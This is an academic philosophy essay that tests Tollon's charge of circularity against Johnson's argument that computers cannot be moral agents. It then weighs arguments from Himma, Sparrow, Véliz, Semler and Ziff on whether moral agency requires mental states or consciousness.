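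1. Do a premise and the conclusion make the same claim when both are in plain words? If so, the argument needs a different premise.
2. Would an informed person who was undecided about the conclusion have reason to accept every premise? If a premise can get support only through the conclusion, the argument begs the question.
3. Does the definition of an important term lead back to that term, so that nobody could apply it to the disputed case without already knowing the answer? If so, the author needs to explain the term in another way.
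4. Could any discovery about the excluded thing change the verdict? If not, the exclusion depends on the meaning of a word, and the author has to argue that the feature behind the word matters.

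## Testing the charge against the text

Tollon makes the charge in the third chapter of his master's thesis, dated December 2019, just after listing Johnson's five conditions for action. He first complains that she gives no argument that only behaviour arising from mental states can be moral action. He thinks that because everyone counts humans as moral agents, she assumes that moral actions require mental states sufficiently like theirs. He then says that her argument is circular. As he summarises it, she concludes that computers are not moral agents because they cannot perform moral actions, and her only reason for saying they cannot is that "they are not moral agents".

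These are different complaints, because a premise can lack a stated reason without begging the question. Tollon connects them with "hence" but does not explain how one leads to the other.

The charge takes up a single paragraph. Tollon then examines the mental-state condition anyway, and objects mainly that nobody can observe another being's mental states. He returned to the subject in *Do others mind?* (2021), whose abstract relies on that objection and does not mention circularity. This omission is weak evidence that he had given up the charge, because the abstract of the thesis does not mention it either. *Toward a coherent account of moral agency*, a conference paper, takes issue with Johnson's sense of "intentionality". In *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?*, Tollon objects that her idea of moral autonomy brings in unsettled questions about free will. Johnson seems not to have published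 a reply to the charge of circularity, so a defence has to come from her 2006 paper.

### The loop and the chain

Johnson's argument is a chain of three steps. Tollon's summary turns it into a loop by changing the first one.

| | The chain | The loop |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Computers do not have the right mental states. | Computers are not moral agents. |
| Next step | So they cannot perform moral actions. | So they cannot perform moral actions. |
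| Conclusion | So they are not moral agents. | So they are not moral agents. |

A circular argument assumes its conclusion, so it gives nobody a reason to accept that conclusion. Johnson's argument begins with a claim about what goes on inside computers. That claim may be false, and she gives little support for it, but it is not her conclusion.

The circularity seems to come from a claim that Tollon attributes to Johnson just before he lists her conditions, that only moral agents can perform moral actions. This claim implies that a computer that is not a moral agent performs no moral actions. But to conclude that computers are not moral agents because they cannot perform moral actions, Johnson needs the converse, that every moral agent can perform moral actions. Tollon draws her conclusion from the first claim, which does not support it. Similarly, if only adults can vote, a child cannot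 vote, but a person who cannot vote may still be an adult.

The two claims are easy to confuse because both are true if "moral agent" means a being that can perform moral actions. Being a parent and having children are connected in the same way. If Tom has no children he is not a parent, and if he is not a parent he has no children. Someone who offered each fact as the only evidence for the other would be arguing in a circle. But if a clerk finds no child of Tom's in the birth records and concludes that he is not a parent, her reasoning is fine, because her evidence comes from the records. The claim about mental states plays the same role in Johnson's argument as the records do in the clerk's.

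Tollon therefore needs to show that this claim depends on the conclusion. It would if nobody could say which mental states are the right ones, or whether a computer has them, without already knowing whether the computer is a moral agent.

### Human minds as the standard

Tollon reads Johnson as holding that the right mental states are simply the ones human beings have, and some of her wording supports this reading. She introduces the five conditions as ones that "human behavior" must meet to count as action, and then uses them as a standard for computers. The conditions work well for telling a person's winks from their blinks, but Johnson would need a further argument to show that nothing without a mind could act, and she does not supply one.

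That is a gap in the argument, but it does not make the argument circular. Johnson describes the states as beliefs, desires and an intending to act, without mentioning human beings or moral agency. Even if she had defined them by pointing to humans, a computer could still have them, unless being human were part of the definition. Similarly, until 2019 scientists defined the kilogram as the mass of a metal cylinder kept near Paris, but other objects could still weigh a kilogram.

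Starting with humans because they are the clearest examples of moral agents is not circular either. Tollon does so himself. He calls Johnson's use of human beings as the standard case understandable, and he requires any acceptable theory to count humans as moral agents. The danger is that humans share many features that may have nothing to do with morality, such as having a liver, so anyone who uses humans as the model has to explain why a particular feature matters.

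Johnson can justify requiring mental states, since they help to explain why nobody blames a person for sneezing. She has more trouble justifying the requirement of freedom. She says that the indeterminism of computers may not be like that of humans in the "morally relevant" way, but she never says what that way is. Indeterminism alone doesn't identify this freedom, since physicists usually regard the decay of a radium atom as non-deterministic too, and nobody can look for a quality that is only described as mysterious. That leaves the connection she draws between freedom and accountability. If freedom is just whatever makes a being accountable, nobody can tell whether a computer has it without first deciding whether the computer could be accountable.

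Humberstone called this kind of circularity inferential, and it affects the case in dispute. Johnson has a partial answer, because she also says that freedom explains why John shoots and Jack does not. But two copies of a program that picks some of its moves at random can also respond differently to the same information, and Johnson would not call either free in the human sense. The story of John and Jack therefore does not identify what the programs lack.

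Tollon comes close to this point in an earlier chapter. He says that Johnson presupposes something "mysterious" and unique about human behaviour, and that she relies on libertarianism about free will, the view that people have free will because their decisions are not determined. But he objects there that libertarianism is controversial, not that Johnson's description of freedom leads back to moral agency. The second objection would have better supported a charge of circularity.

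### "Behavior arising from moral agency"

The clearest evidence for Tollon's charge is a parenthesis he does not cite when making it. Returning to the first condition, Johnson writes that an action "(behavior arising from moral agency)" requires the agent's internal states to cause the outward event. If the parenthesis defines "action", and a moral agent is a being that can perform moral actions, then a moral agent is a being capable of behaviour that arises from moral agency. That definition is circular, and nobody could use it to decide whether a computer is a moral agent.

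The parenthesis is also wrong as an account of action. A two-year-old who hides her brother's shoe does so on purpose, but she is not a moral agent. Himma says that only an agent can be a moral agent, but he distinguishes agency from moral agency, which he connects with accountability.

However, Johnson's argument would lose nothing it needs if the parenthesis were deleted. On the previous page, she explains action by listing its conditions, none of which mentions moral agency. The first refers to "an agent", but "a being" would work just as well. She also says that there can be no moral agency where there can be no reason explanation. This explains moral agency partly through reasons, not the other way round.

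Johnson could instead adopt Brey's (2014) definitions without changing a premise of her argument. Brey describes actions as intentional behaviour that depends on a capacity for rational thought, and says that people typically explain them by the agent's intentional states. An agent is a being that can perform actions. A moral agent is a special kind of agent, and Brey says that we expect one to have a developed capacity for moral reasoning, judgment and action. The definitions start with mental states, and each term depends only on earlier ones, so none depends on moral agency.

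### Crediting things with minds

Even if all the definitions were good, the argument could also be circular in how it uses evidence for minds. Suppose someone credits a being with beliefs only if she already accepts it as a moral agent. She denies that computers have beliefs because they are not moral agents, and denies that they are moral agents because they have no beliefs.

People do not usually decide what has a mind in this way. They say that a toddler thinks the biscuits are in the tin, or that a dog wants to go out, without regarding either as a moral agent. Philosophers can also study the states of computers without taking a view on whether computers are moral agents. For example, Johnson says in a footnote that Fetzer considered whether these states might be mental because they have semantics, meaning roughly that they stand for things, and that Stahl looked at the information they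 carry.

Johnson's reason for denying mental states to computers is harder to interpret. She says that extending the word "mental" to them seems to "blur rather than clarify what moral agency is". She may mean that this would let computers count as moral agents when they are not. If so, her reason for the factual premise depends on her conclusion, and Tollon is right about this part of her argument.

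She may instead mean that using a word in two senses causes confusion. Someone could show that a chess program has "beliefs" in some thin sense, and then treat it as if it had the kind of beliefs that help to make people answerable. This reading fits her preceding remark that people who talk about a computer's mental states are speaking metaphorically. The warning is reasonable and not circular. But it assumes that the states of computers differ from those of people in some way that matters, and she does not say how. The more charitable reading therefore leaves the factual premise with almost no support.

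### What Johnson claims for her premises

Johnson chooses to use the traditional conception of moral agency without defending it, so a defender can reply that she concludes only that computers are not moral agents if the traditional account is right. Similarly, a tax adviser who says that a gift is taxable under current law does not have to show that the law is good, and nobody would call her reasoning circular for leaving that out.

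This reply defends the mental-state condition well, but it does not support the factual premise, because the five conditions cover only what a being must have in order to act, not whether computers have it.

The reply also defends only part of what Johnson concludes. In her final section, she first makes a conditional claim, that computers cannot meet a key requirement of the traditional account. Two sentences later she drops the condition and says that they can never be moral agents. She also says that people who view computers as independent moral agents "go wrong". Someone who rejects the traditional account could accept the conditional claim and still disagree with the other two. To show that this person is mistaken, Johnson needs an argument for the account itself.

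She cannot get one from her remark that people have always presumed the states behind an action to be mental, because an old presumption can still be false. The remark does count against the suspicion that philosophers invented the mental-state condition to exclude computers, since they held it long before anyone built one. Many of them also believed that angels existed and could sin, so they did not limit moral agency to humans. But for most of that history no machine could hold a conversation or fly a plane, so philosophers had little reason to ask whether something without a mind could act.

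Johnson remarks that talk of "internal" and "external" states "may well beg the question", but her worry is only about those two words, so she is not admitting what Tollon accuses her of. She sets the worry aside because people apply the words to computers and to human beings in roughly the same way. She does not examine the word "mental" in this way, although it also comes from the tradition of separating mind from body. She could have asked whether people can pick out a computer's mental states in roughly the way they pick out a person's. Functionalists about the mind would say they can. Johnson would need to explain why a rough similarity is enough for "internal" but not for "mental".

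The mental-state condition is compatible with either answer about whether computers can be moral agents. Powers accepts nearly the same condition as Johnson, including the requirement of intending, and still concludes that future computers could be genuine moral agents. He doesn't lower the standard to reach that conclusion, since he rejects the idea that people should merely treat computers as if they had the required mental states. His position would be contradictory if the condition already ruled out computers, but it is consistent, even if he is wrong about what computers can do.

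### Openly restricting moral agency to human beings

Some writers do explicitly restrict moral agency to humans. Fritz, Brandt and colleagues, a group from moral theology and information systems research, argue that the terms "moral agent" and "moral agency" should apply only to humans. Their opponents describe AI systems as agents because they think this is the only way to make sense of what the technology contributes when people and computers work together. Fritz and colleagues think an explanation of such cases is satisfactory, both as a description and for the purposes of ethics, only if it keeps these terms for the humans involved.

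Suppose a company uses a program to sort job applications, and the program rejects good candidates because of their age. Under the restriction, an investigator can describe everything the program did and how much difference it made. But the only wrongdoers she can name are people, such as the managers who bought the program and never checked its results.

The account excludes computers by definition, because no discovery about a program could make it a moral agent. This is not a fault here, since the paper states the restriction openly and gives reasons for it. Opponents can reply with cases that people understand better when they call the machine an agent.

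The disadvantage of this kind of argument is that it supports only a conclusion about how people should use a term, and cannot show that no machine will ever have beliefs or deserve blame. Johnson could adopt a similar restriction, since she thinks it is dangerous to attribute independent moral agency to computers. But she would then have to give up the claim that she has found something computers lack.

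### A verdict on each kind of circularity

Tollon is mistaken if he means that Johnson uses her conclusion as a premise. Her factual premise is that computers have no beliefs, desires or intendings, and her conclusion is that they cannot act morally or immorally. These claims differ, because the toddler has beliefs and desires and is still not a moral agent.

Whether Johnson begs the question depends on which premise is at issue. A reader who is undecided about computers has some reason to accept the mental-state condition. Johnson points out, for example, that people do not hold someone responsible for consequences that person could not have foreseen, and what people can foresee depends on what they know and believe. The reader might still find the condition too strict, but can consider it without settling anything about machines. Johnson gives no comparable reason to believe that computers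 lack mental states. That omission does not show that the factual premise begs the question, because someone else may be able to support it. The premise would beg the question if the only objection to calling a computer's states mental were that computers would then count as moral agents.

The parenthesis about action makes the paper circular if it is a definition, but deleting it solves the problem. The circularity about freedom is harder to remove, because Johnson has no other description of freedom that separates people from unpredictable machines. This second circularity damages her fallback argument that computers would lack intendings even if some of their states were mental, but not her shorter argument, which relies on computers having no mental states at all.

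The mental-state condition does not exclude computers by definition, since a computer found to have beliefs and intendings could meet it. The factual premise comes much closer to excluding them by definition. Johnson treats talk of a computer's mental states as a metaphor or an extended use of the word, and she mentions no possible discovery about a computer that would make such talk literally true. If no such discovery is possible, her premise only reports how she uses "mental", just as "submarines do not swim" reports how English speakers use a verb. To avoid this, she would have to name a feature that human mental states have and computer states lack. Tollon directed his charge at the mental-state condition, but he would have had a stronger case against the factual premise and the appeal to freedom.

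## Defending the mental-state condition without assuming that machines fail it

Johnson could answer Tollon's complaint about the mental-state condition by giving reasons for it that would persuade someone who had never heard of a computer. Philosophers have offered several candidates. Some would show only that a moral agent needs mental states of some kind, such as beliefs and intentions. Others would show that it must be phenomenally conscious, or even have human-like emotions. Johnson needs to establish only the first of these conclusions, since her conditions for action do not mention feelings.

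### Accidents and ignorance

A nurse gives a patient an injection, and he dies. If a pharmacist mislabeled the vial and the nurse had no way of knowing, she does not deserve blame. If she knew that the vial held poison and wanted him dead, she is a murderer. She makes the same movement in both cases, and the difference in blame comes from what she believed and intended.

Such cases support the following argument:

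1. A being does not deserve blame for a harm if it neither intended the harm nor knew about it, and its ignorance was not its own fault.
2. A being without mental states never intends or knows anything, and its ignorance is never its own fault.
3. So a being without mental states never deserves blame.

The evidence for the first premise comes from people, and perhaps beliefs affect blame only in beings that have them. But ignorance excuses the nurse because nobody could reasonably expect her to refrain from giving the injection when nothing she knew counted against it. That explanation does not depend on her being human, and it applies even more clearly to something that never knows anything.

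People blame a man who leaves the family dog in a hot car, even if he forgot it was there. King (2022), in *Responsibility and Consciousness*, points out that people often refuse to excuse a lack of awareness, and do not always look for some earlier moment when the wrongdoer was at fault. An unreflective act can even seem to reveal more about a person than a deliberate one. These cases challenge the view that wrongdoers must be aware of what they are doing at the time. But they are compatible with the mental-state condition because, unlike a shelf that falls on the dog, the man knew that he had put the dog in the car and could have remembered it.

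Some people escape blame because they were not conscious. Kenneth Parks, a Canadian, drove to his in-laws' home and killed his mother-in-law, apparently while sleepwalking, and a jury acquitted him. *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility, by Neil Levy*, a book review in The Philosophers' Magazine, describes how Levy, a philosopher, explains such cases. He argues that the mind broadcasts conscious information to all its parts, which lets people act as agents rather than automatons. He concludes that responsibility requires consciousness.

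Levy means access consciousness, however. Madva (2019), in *Equal Rights for Zombies?*, interprets him as saying that the felt quality of experience is entirely unnecessary for responsibility, and argues that it matters too. The case of Parks cannot settle this dispute, since a sleepwalker presumably lacks both kinds of consciousness. The argument from excuses therefore shows that moral agents need mental states they can use in deciding what to do, but not that these states must feel like anything.

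### Ill will and indifference

On one influential view, the nurse's excuse works because blame is a response to how people regard one another. P. F. Strawson defended this view in his 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment". He imagines someone treading on his hand, in a passage that Pamela Hieronymi quotes in *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals*. It may hurt just as much whether the person was trying to help him or acted out of contempt or malice, but he will feel real resentment only in the second case. Strawson called resentment and similar responses "reactive attitudes". Mason (2013) explains in *Attitudes, Reactive* that they are responses to the good will, ill will or indifference that people show towards each other and themselves.

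If Strawson is right about blame, the mental-state condition follows in two steps:

1. A being deserves blame only if its conduct shows ill will or indifference towards others.
2. Ill will and indifference are mental, since they consist in what a being wants for others or how much weight it gives to their interests.
3. So only a being with mental states can deserve blame.

"Indifference" needs a careful definition, because a falling rock has no concern for the people below, yet nobody resents it. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, quotes helpful definitions from the philosopher Nomy Arpaly. Good will is responsiveness to moral reasons, and ill will is responsiveness to sinister reasons, which it is never moral to act on. Between them is a deficiency of good will, which includes indifference to things that matter morally. Suppose a driver knocks down a cyclist and drives on because he is late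 for dinner. He is indifferent in a way the rock is not, because he knows that the cyclist is hurt and lets dinner count for more.

Strawson also describes people whom it makes no sense to resent at all. Russell explains the difference between an excuse, which shows that nothing was wrong with the person's will on this occasion, and an exemption, which shows that the person is not a suitable target for resentment in general. Infants and seriously deranged people are exempt. Others take what Strawson calls the "objective attitude" towards them, managing them without trying to reason with them. The Open University's teaching material on the essay gives the child and the addict as examples. These are all human beings, exempted because of what they can understand and control, so a philosopher could accept all of this without having any opinion about computers.

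Strawson's account does not obviously require the wrongdoer to feel anything, because the victim is the one who feels resentment. A man may ruin a colleague's career with little emotion, and she may resent him more for that. Antill (2024) argues in *Robots and reactive attitudes* that a sophisticated artificial intelligence could be a suitable object of reactive attitudes, such as love, even if it were not conscious. This conclusion can be doubted, but it is consistent with the idea that blame responds to the quality of someone's will.

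Basing the condition on blame raises a more general worry. *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals* describes a reading of Strawson on which nobody can justify or criticise a whole practice by using ideas that get their meaning from that practice. If "ill will" is such an idea, Strawson's account describes what blame is like but cannot prove to an outsider that blame ought to be like that. A defender of a functional account could then propose a different practice for machines. Johnson could still say that blame as people know it requires mental states, but she would need a further argument to show that no other practice could deserve to be called blame.

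### Pride and shame

Himma argues that moral agency requires consciousness as well. He begins with two capacities that philosophers generally consider necessary, free choice and knowledge of right and wrong. To know right from wrong, a being must have moral concepts, understand basic principles such as the one against harming people, recognize which facts make a principle relevant, and apply the principle correctly in clear cases. For example, it must recognize that the principle against harm applies to pointing a loaded gun at someone's head and pulling the trigger.

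Himma imagines someone who injects a man with a drug that makes him uncontrollably angry, so that what the man does next is not freely chosen. This is a good reason to require that moral agents have some control over what they do, but not to accept Johnson's view that freedom must be non-deterministic. The man's excuse is that the drug overpowered him, and that excuse would be just as good if ordinary decisions also had fixed causes.

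Himma acknowledges that neither capacity, as he describes it, mentions consciousness. He thinks that both presuppose it, and he has a separate argument from accountability:

1. Moral agents are accountable for what they do.
2. If a being is accountable, then praise, reward, censure and punishment can be rational responses to its conduct.
3. These responses are rational only towards beings that can have conscious states such as pride and shame.
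4. So only conscious beings can be moral agents.

The third premise is plausible because people often want a wrongdoer to feel ashamed. But censure has other purposes. A newspaper may condemn a minister for taking bribes in order to warn voters, to support the people he cheated, or to make him pay the money back. If he is incapable of shame, the criticism still makes sense for these reasons, and most readers would think worse of him.

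Himma could reply that the minister must at least be the kind of being that normally feels shame. That would explain why people condemn him and not a faulty cash machine, but his knowing that the money was not his would also explain it. Strawson's essay does not support Himma's reply. Strawson includes guilt and remorse among the reactive attitudes, and The Open University reports that he thought these were connected to resentment "humanly" and "not merely logically". How emotions are connected in people does not settle whether a different kind of being could be accountable without them.

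Himma's evidence also begs the question against people who deny that consciousness is necessary for moral agency. He says it seems irrational to praise or censure something that is not conscious, "no matter how otherwise sophisticated its computational abilities might be". But his opponents dispute whether a sophisticated system must be conscious to be accountable, and a reader who is undecided about that will be undecided about this premise too. The argument does not beg the question against people who think that computers might be conscious, because Himma concludes only that whether computers can be moral agents depends on whether they can be conscious.

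### Punishment and suffering

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asks who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon committed a war crime. Suppose a robot aircraft, for reasons of its own, bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. One could hold the programmers, the commanding officer or the machine responsible. Sparrow rejects the last option because he thinks nobody can punish a machine unless it can suffer.

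Without the robots, his reasoning is this:

1. A being can be responsible for a wrong only if it is possible to punish it.
2. It is possible to punish a being only if it can suffer.
3. Only a conscious being can suffer.
4. So only a conscious being can be responsible for a wrong.

The second premise has some support from ordinary cases. A prison sentence is a punishment because prisoners want to be elsewhere. Véliz says that locking a robot in a cell would not punish something that "feels nothing and values nothing". But a being might value things without feeling anything. If such a being wanted to be free, keeping it in a cell would frustrate that desire. Whether this is enough for punishment depends on whether punishment has to hurt or only has to take away something the offender wants.

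In *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* (2023), Cogley replies to Sparrow that engineers will someday be able to build military robots that respond to moral considerations and to human criticism and blame. Such robots would be blameworthy, and people would have reasons to punish them, partly because punishing them would have good effects. But if good effects alone made something a punishment, people could punish any program that learns from penalties, however simple. Cogley's reply therefore depends on the requirement that the robots respond to moral considerations, which is a requirement about what they can understand.

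The first premise is weaker than the second. People are responsible for good deeds as well as bad ones, and responsibility for returning a lost wallet has nothing to do with punishment. Someone can also be to blame for a wrong when nobody can punish him. A bomber who dies in his own explosion is still to blame for the other deaths. Sparrow could say that the bomber was punishable while he lived. But the bomber's responsibility seems to come from what he knew and intended, which would be the same even if nobody could ever have punished him.

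Courts also fine companies, which feel nothing. Semler mentions companies as possible moral agents without consciousness but does not rely on them, because a defender of the consciousness requirement could say that the company's conscious members are what matter. So the example shows that punishment need not fall on something that itself suffers, but not that punishment would make sense if nobody suffered.

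Sparrow's premises do not assume that machines fail the mental-state condition, and someone could arrive at them by thinking about prisons. He does assume that responsibility must come with the sanctions that work on human beings. He may not need to say more for his own purposes, because he thinks that if robots became able to suffer, they would deserve as much protection as the soldiers they replace, and there would be no point in sending them to war instead.

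### Feeling and moral reasons

Véliz gives the fullest argument that moral agents must be sentient, by which she means at least able to feel pleasure and pain. She adapts the philosophical zombie to ethics by imagining a "moral zombie" that gives to charity and protects the vulnerable, and can also betray and threaten people, but never feels empathy or guilt. She argues that it could not be a moral agent.

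She starts from eight meanings of "autonomy" that Arpaly collected and rejects most of them as tests of moral agency. A tornado, for example, gets about without human help. She also rejects the moral right to run one's own life, because having that right already presupposes moral agency. (A test based on it would be circular in the way that Tollon thinks Johnson's argument is.) Two meanings survive, governing oneself and responding to reasons. Her argument from these is roughly as follows:

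1. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons.
2. A being can act for moral reasons only if it values something.
3. A being that does not feel cannot value anything.
4. So only a sentient being can be a moral agent.

One of Véliz's examples is a robot that offers to carry someone's heavy groceries. A person would see the stranger's aching arms as a reason to help, but she says they only trigger an instruction in the robot. Another example is the software that for-profit US colleges use to find poor and vulnerable people who might enrol. The software cannot wonder whether its work is wrong or leave for a more ethical job.

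These examples are convincing, but they do not isolate feeling. The college software also cannot question its goals, form a view about poverty or understand what a college is, and any of these failures would explain why it is not a moral agent. The moral zombie is a better test, because it differs from a human being only in having no experiences. Véliz is much more cautious about that case. Suppose a woman asks a zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts, and it stops. Véliz says it is "unclear" that the zombie is responding to the woman's reason if it has never felt pain. By the end of the paper, she describes moral zombies as incoherent, but she needs the third premise to get there from this more cautious claim.

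She supports that premise with an account of how people make moral decisions. They imagine what an action would do to others and remember what pain or happiness is like. They may flinch at the thought of injuring someone or smile at the thought of pleasing a friend. She calls this an "internal moral lab". She also appeals to Hume, who thought that beliefs never move anyone to act without passions.

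The account of the moral lab may be accurate about many people, but it does not show that every moral agent must work this way. Hume's principle is more promising because it applies to motivation in general, but it yields Véliz's conclusion only if passions are feelings. Many present-day followers of Hume define a desire as a state that combines with beliefs to produce action. On that definition, a being might have desires and feel nothing.

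In *Once More Without Feeling*, Mogensen argues that there could be individuals whose choices others ought to respect even though their lives cannot go well or badly for them. If he is right, autonomy does not require a capacity for happiness or suffering, although on some plausible views it still requires consciousness.

Véliz also warns that if people call algorithms moral agents, the humans who design and use them will escape blame. This warning, like Johnson's, is a reason to be careful with the term, but it isn't evidence about what moral agency requires.

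### Semler's moral agent without consciousness

Semler replies to all these arguments. She imagines philosophers and engineers trying to build a robot that is a moral agent. They can give it any capacity except phenomenal consciousness. She considers four capacities that moral agency seems to require and argues that the robot could have each of them.

Action requires beliefs, desires and intentions. Drivers often brake or turn the wheel without noticing, which suggests that action need not be conscious. Desires are harder to separate from consciousness than beliefs are, because wanting something often has a feel. But Semler gives the example of Thea, who wants a marker so that she can write on a whiteboard and need not feel anything in wanting it. Some philosophers connect desire with pleasure. Semler answers that if getting what one wants causes pleasure, the pleasure is separate from the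 desire.

These examples show that conscious people have some mental states they do not feel, but not that a being that had never felt anything could have mental states. Semler has to rely on theories of belief and desire to support the latter claim, and she is right that the most popular ones do not mention feeling. Whether any computer meets those theories' requirements is a separate question.

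A moral agent also needs moral concepts, such as wrongness and pain. Semler accepts that someone who has never felt pain lacks part of the concept. But the robot could know that beings in pain want it to stop, that pain changes how they behave, and that causing it is bad. She thinks this is enough for the robot to know its obligations. The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno disagrees, and compares a being without moral emotions to a blind woman whose device tells her the frequency of light that objects reflect. He argues that she can say which things are red but cannot grasp why certain colours make people calm or happy. Semler replies that the woman could learn these connections and even work some out. For example, she might infer that red suggests anger because fire and blood are red.

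Semler divides the third capacity, responsiveness to moral reasons, into three parts. Aleks can take a short route home and injure a bystander, or take a longer one and hurt nobody. He has to notice the bystander, treat the injury as a reason against the short route, and be able to change his plans in response. People often notice suffering because it upsets them, but they can also learn about it from a report. Feelings can also mislead them, as when fear or self-interest makes the wrong choice attractive. Semler concludes that having the information and acting on it is what matters. If the robot believes that helping a stranger is right, wants to do what is right, and therefore helps, it has acted for a moral reason.

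Véliz holds that one must feel the pull of a reason. Semler replies that people sometimes follow their judgment when they feel no pull, or when they feel a pull in the other direction. Véliz could answer that those people have felt the pull of reasons on other occasions and may have learned from it. But then she would be making a different claim, that feeling is needed to become a moral agent, and that claim needs its own evidence.

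The last capacity is moral understanding. Someone could follow a moral rulebook perfectly without understanding why its rules are right. Semler borrows the philosopher Alison Hills's list of abilities that such a person would lack, none of which is a feeling. People who understand why an action is wrong can follow another person's explanation, give one in their own words, and work out what to say about a similar case.

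The obvious objection is that a being that had never felt anything would not know what is so bad about pain. Véliz holds that a moral agent need not have felt every kind of pain, since a woman can sympathise with another in labour without having given birth, but that it must have some sense of what pleasure and pain are like. Semler doubts that a little experience helps that much. Someone who has been sad may be wrong to think she therefore understands depression. People also know that it is wrong to hurt an octopus, although they cannot imagine what the octopus feels.

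The octopus example doesn't support Semler's claim well. People worry about hurting an octopus because they suspect it feels something like what they call pain, and they know from their own lives why that would be bad. Her example of depression is better, but it shows only that a little experience is not enough for full understanding. Some experience might still be necessary. Semler admits that her claim is partly speculative, since no known being has moral understanding without consciousness. She says her opponents must explain why knowing that pain is bad is not enough, and why some acquaintance with pain would supply what is missing.

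The case of psychopaths does not settle whether moral agency requires feeling. Véliz describes psychopaths as intelligent people who can report what others think is right but feel no guilt or sympathy, and she agrees with those who deny that they are full moral agents. Semler offers two other explanations. Psychopaths may be moral agents who behave badly, or they may fail to be moral agents because they govern themselves poorly, not because they lack feeling. To choose between these explanations, one would have to find people who lack only these feelings.

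### Motivation and the true sense of moral agency

Semler also considers whether a being without consciousness would have any motive to be moral. People often help others because it feels good or because they would feel guilty if they did not. She answers that most philosophers reject the theory that people act only for their own pleasure. If some people do the right thing because it is right, a moral motive need not aim at a feeling.

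That answer overlooks that a feeling can move someone without being their goal. A father who runs into the road to save his child is not trying to feel better, but his fear for the child may be what makes him run. Semler's better reply is that the robot could want other people to be well off, and this desire could cause it to help them. She suggests it might even have fewer selfish desires than people do, since it would get no pleasure from satisfying them. Véliz would deny that this is real caring, but Semler can reasonably ask what the feeling adds if the desire is strong enough to produce the same help with the same sacrifice.

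The other objection is that Semler has described something less than true moral agency. She defines a moral agent as a genuine source of moral action, able to act for moral reasons and to be morally responsible. She says that anyone who counts only conscious actions as genuine in this sense must explain why, and may have to accept that actions conscious people perform without awareness do not count either. She concedes that her argument will not persuade people, such as Strawson, whose theories of responsibility centre on emotions. She may be conceding too much, because the emotions Strawson emphasises are mostly those of the people who do the blaming.

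Semler's stronger conclusion is that the robot would be a moral agent. Her weaker one is that anyone who requires consciousness for moral agency must now say which capacity the robot lacks. Her arguments support the weaker conclusion well, but they support the stronger one only if a being without experiences can have beliefs and desires.

Nobody seems to have published a reply to Semler's paper yet. *Artificial Persons* (2026) lists her argument among several accounts of agency, personhood and moral standing that do not rely on consciousness. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) leaves open whether full moral agency requires it. Semler herself thinks consciousness matters. In *Moral Agents Unlike Us* (2025), she argues that some decisions should be left to human moral agents because artificial ones without consciousness would have a different moral status and no felt emotions. These differences may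 explain some of the appeal of Himma's and Sparrow's arguments. Praising a being that cannot enjoy praise does seem partly pointless, but that could be a fact about praise rather than about who is responsible.

Although Semler rejects the consciousness requirement, she accepts that moral agents need mental states. She finds it hard to see how a being without any beliefs could have moral obligations. So one can accept the mental-state condition and still allow that a machine without feelings might be a moral agent if it had beliefs, desires and intentions.

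### Beings that are neither human nor machines

We can test whether an argument relies on a human model by applying it to beings that are neither human nor machines. For example, visitors from another planet might promise grain to a starving country, then break the promise because they can sell the grain elsewhere, knowing that people will die as a result. They feel gladness and dismay, but they have never felt shame or pain.

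It would be natural to blame the visitors, since they understood what they were doing and cared more about profit than about people's lives. The arguments from excuses and ill will began with human cases, but they give the right result here because they identify features that the visitors share with people. Himma's argument would wrongly exclude the visitors if it required pride and shame in particular, as would Sparrow's if it required pain, or Véliz's if it required a moral agent to flinch at the thought of hurting someone. All three could avoid this by requiring only conscious experience of some kind.

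Suppose the visitors feel nothing. Some people would still blame them, since they knew the consequences and chose the money. Others would say that a being with no feelings cannot really care about money or anything else. This is the disagreement between Semler and Véliz, and the example involves no machines. Someone can therefore require consciousness for moral agency without assuming that computers lack moral agency. But neither Himma's appeal to what seems irrational nor Véliz's description of how people make decisions will persuade a reader who is unsure about these visitors.

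Johnson can defend the mental-state condition without winning that dispute. She can use the arguments from excuses and ill will, which require a moral agent to know things, intend things and give weight to other people's interests. Those arguments do not support her further claim that an intending must come from non-deterministic freedom. Before blaming the visitors, people might well ask whether somebody had threatened or drugged them, but few would need to know whether the visitors' brains obey deterministic laws.

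## Showing that computers do or do not have the required states

Even if every moral agent needs beliefs and intentions, ruling out computers requires showing that they lack them. Philosophers have argued that they do from the meaning of words such as "robot" and "feel", from the way programs handle symbols, and from the fact that people design machines. If no discovery about a computer could have made such an argument fail, it excludes computers by definition, and we learn nothing about computers from it.

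### Ziff on what robots cannot literally do

In "The Feelings of Robots" (1959), the philosopher Paul Ziff argued that robots cannot have feelings because they are mechanisms, not living creatures. He thought that "feels tired" makes literal sense only when people say it of living things, so "The robot feels tired" contradicts itself. He took the same view of reasoning and intending, and held that a robot may calculate but does not literally reason, and may take a book but cannot borrow one. *Why Life is Necessary for Mind* (2010), which defends a similar position, describes his thesis as semantic rather than empirical.

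Building a better robot could not refute Ziff's argument. J. J. C. Smart argued against Ziff at the time. Okamoto (2018) returns to their exchange in *"The Feeling of Robots" Debate* and points out that Ziff's argument does not depend on any particular technology, so later advances in AI have not by themselves settled it.

*Can Machines Think?*, an essay on Alan Turing's views, says the word "machine" involves the same kind of exclusion, because people define a machine as something without intelligence or consciousness. Nobody can learn from that definition whether a computer is a machine in this sense.

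Ziff also had an argument that does not rest on usage. A robot does whatever its maker wants, so its maker could have it act tired after lifting a feather, or cry out when someone strokes it gently. Its cries would then be no evidence of pain. This is right if the maker chose each response separately. But an actor can also groan on cue, and that doesn't show that actors never feel pain. Ziff still needs his claim about life to show that robots have no feelings, and not only that their behavior is unreliable evidence of feeling.

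*Why Life is Necessary for Mind* argues that life matters because living things have needs and interests, which people refer to when they explain their behaviour. A dog goes to its bowl because it needs water, whereas a robot has no concerns beyond those of its designers. This argument is better than an appeal to usage because it names a feature and explains why that feature is important. However, it supports only the claim that something must matter to an agent, not that the agent must be made of living cells.

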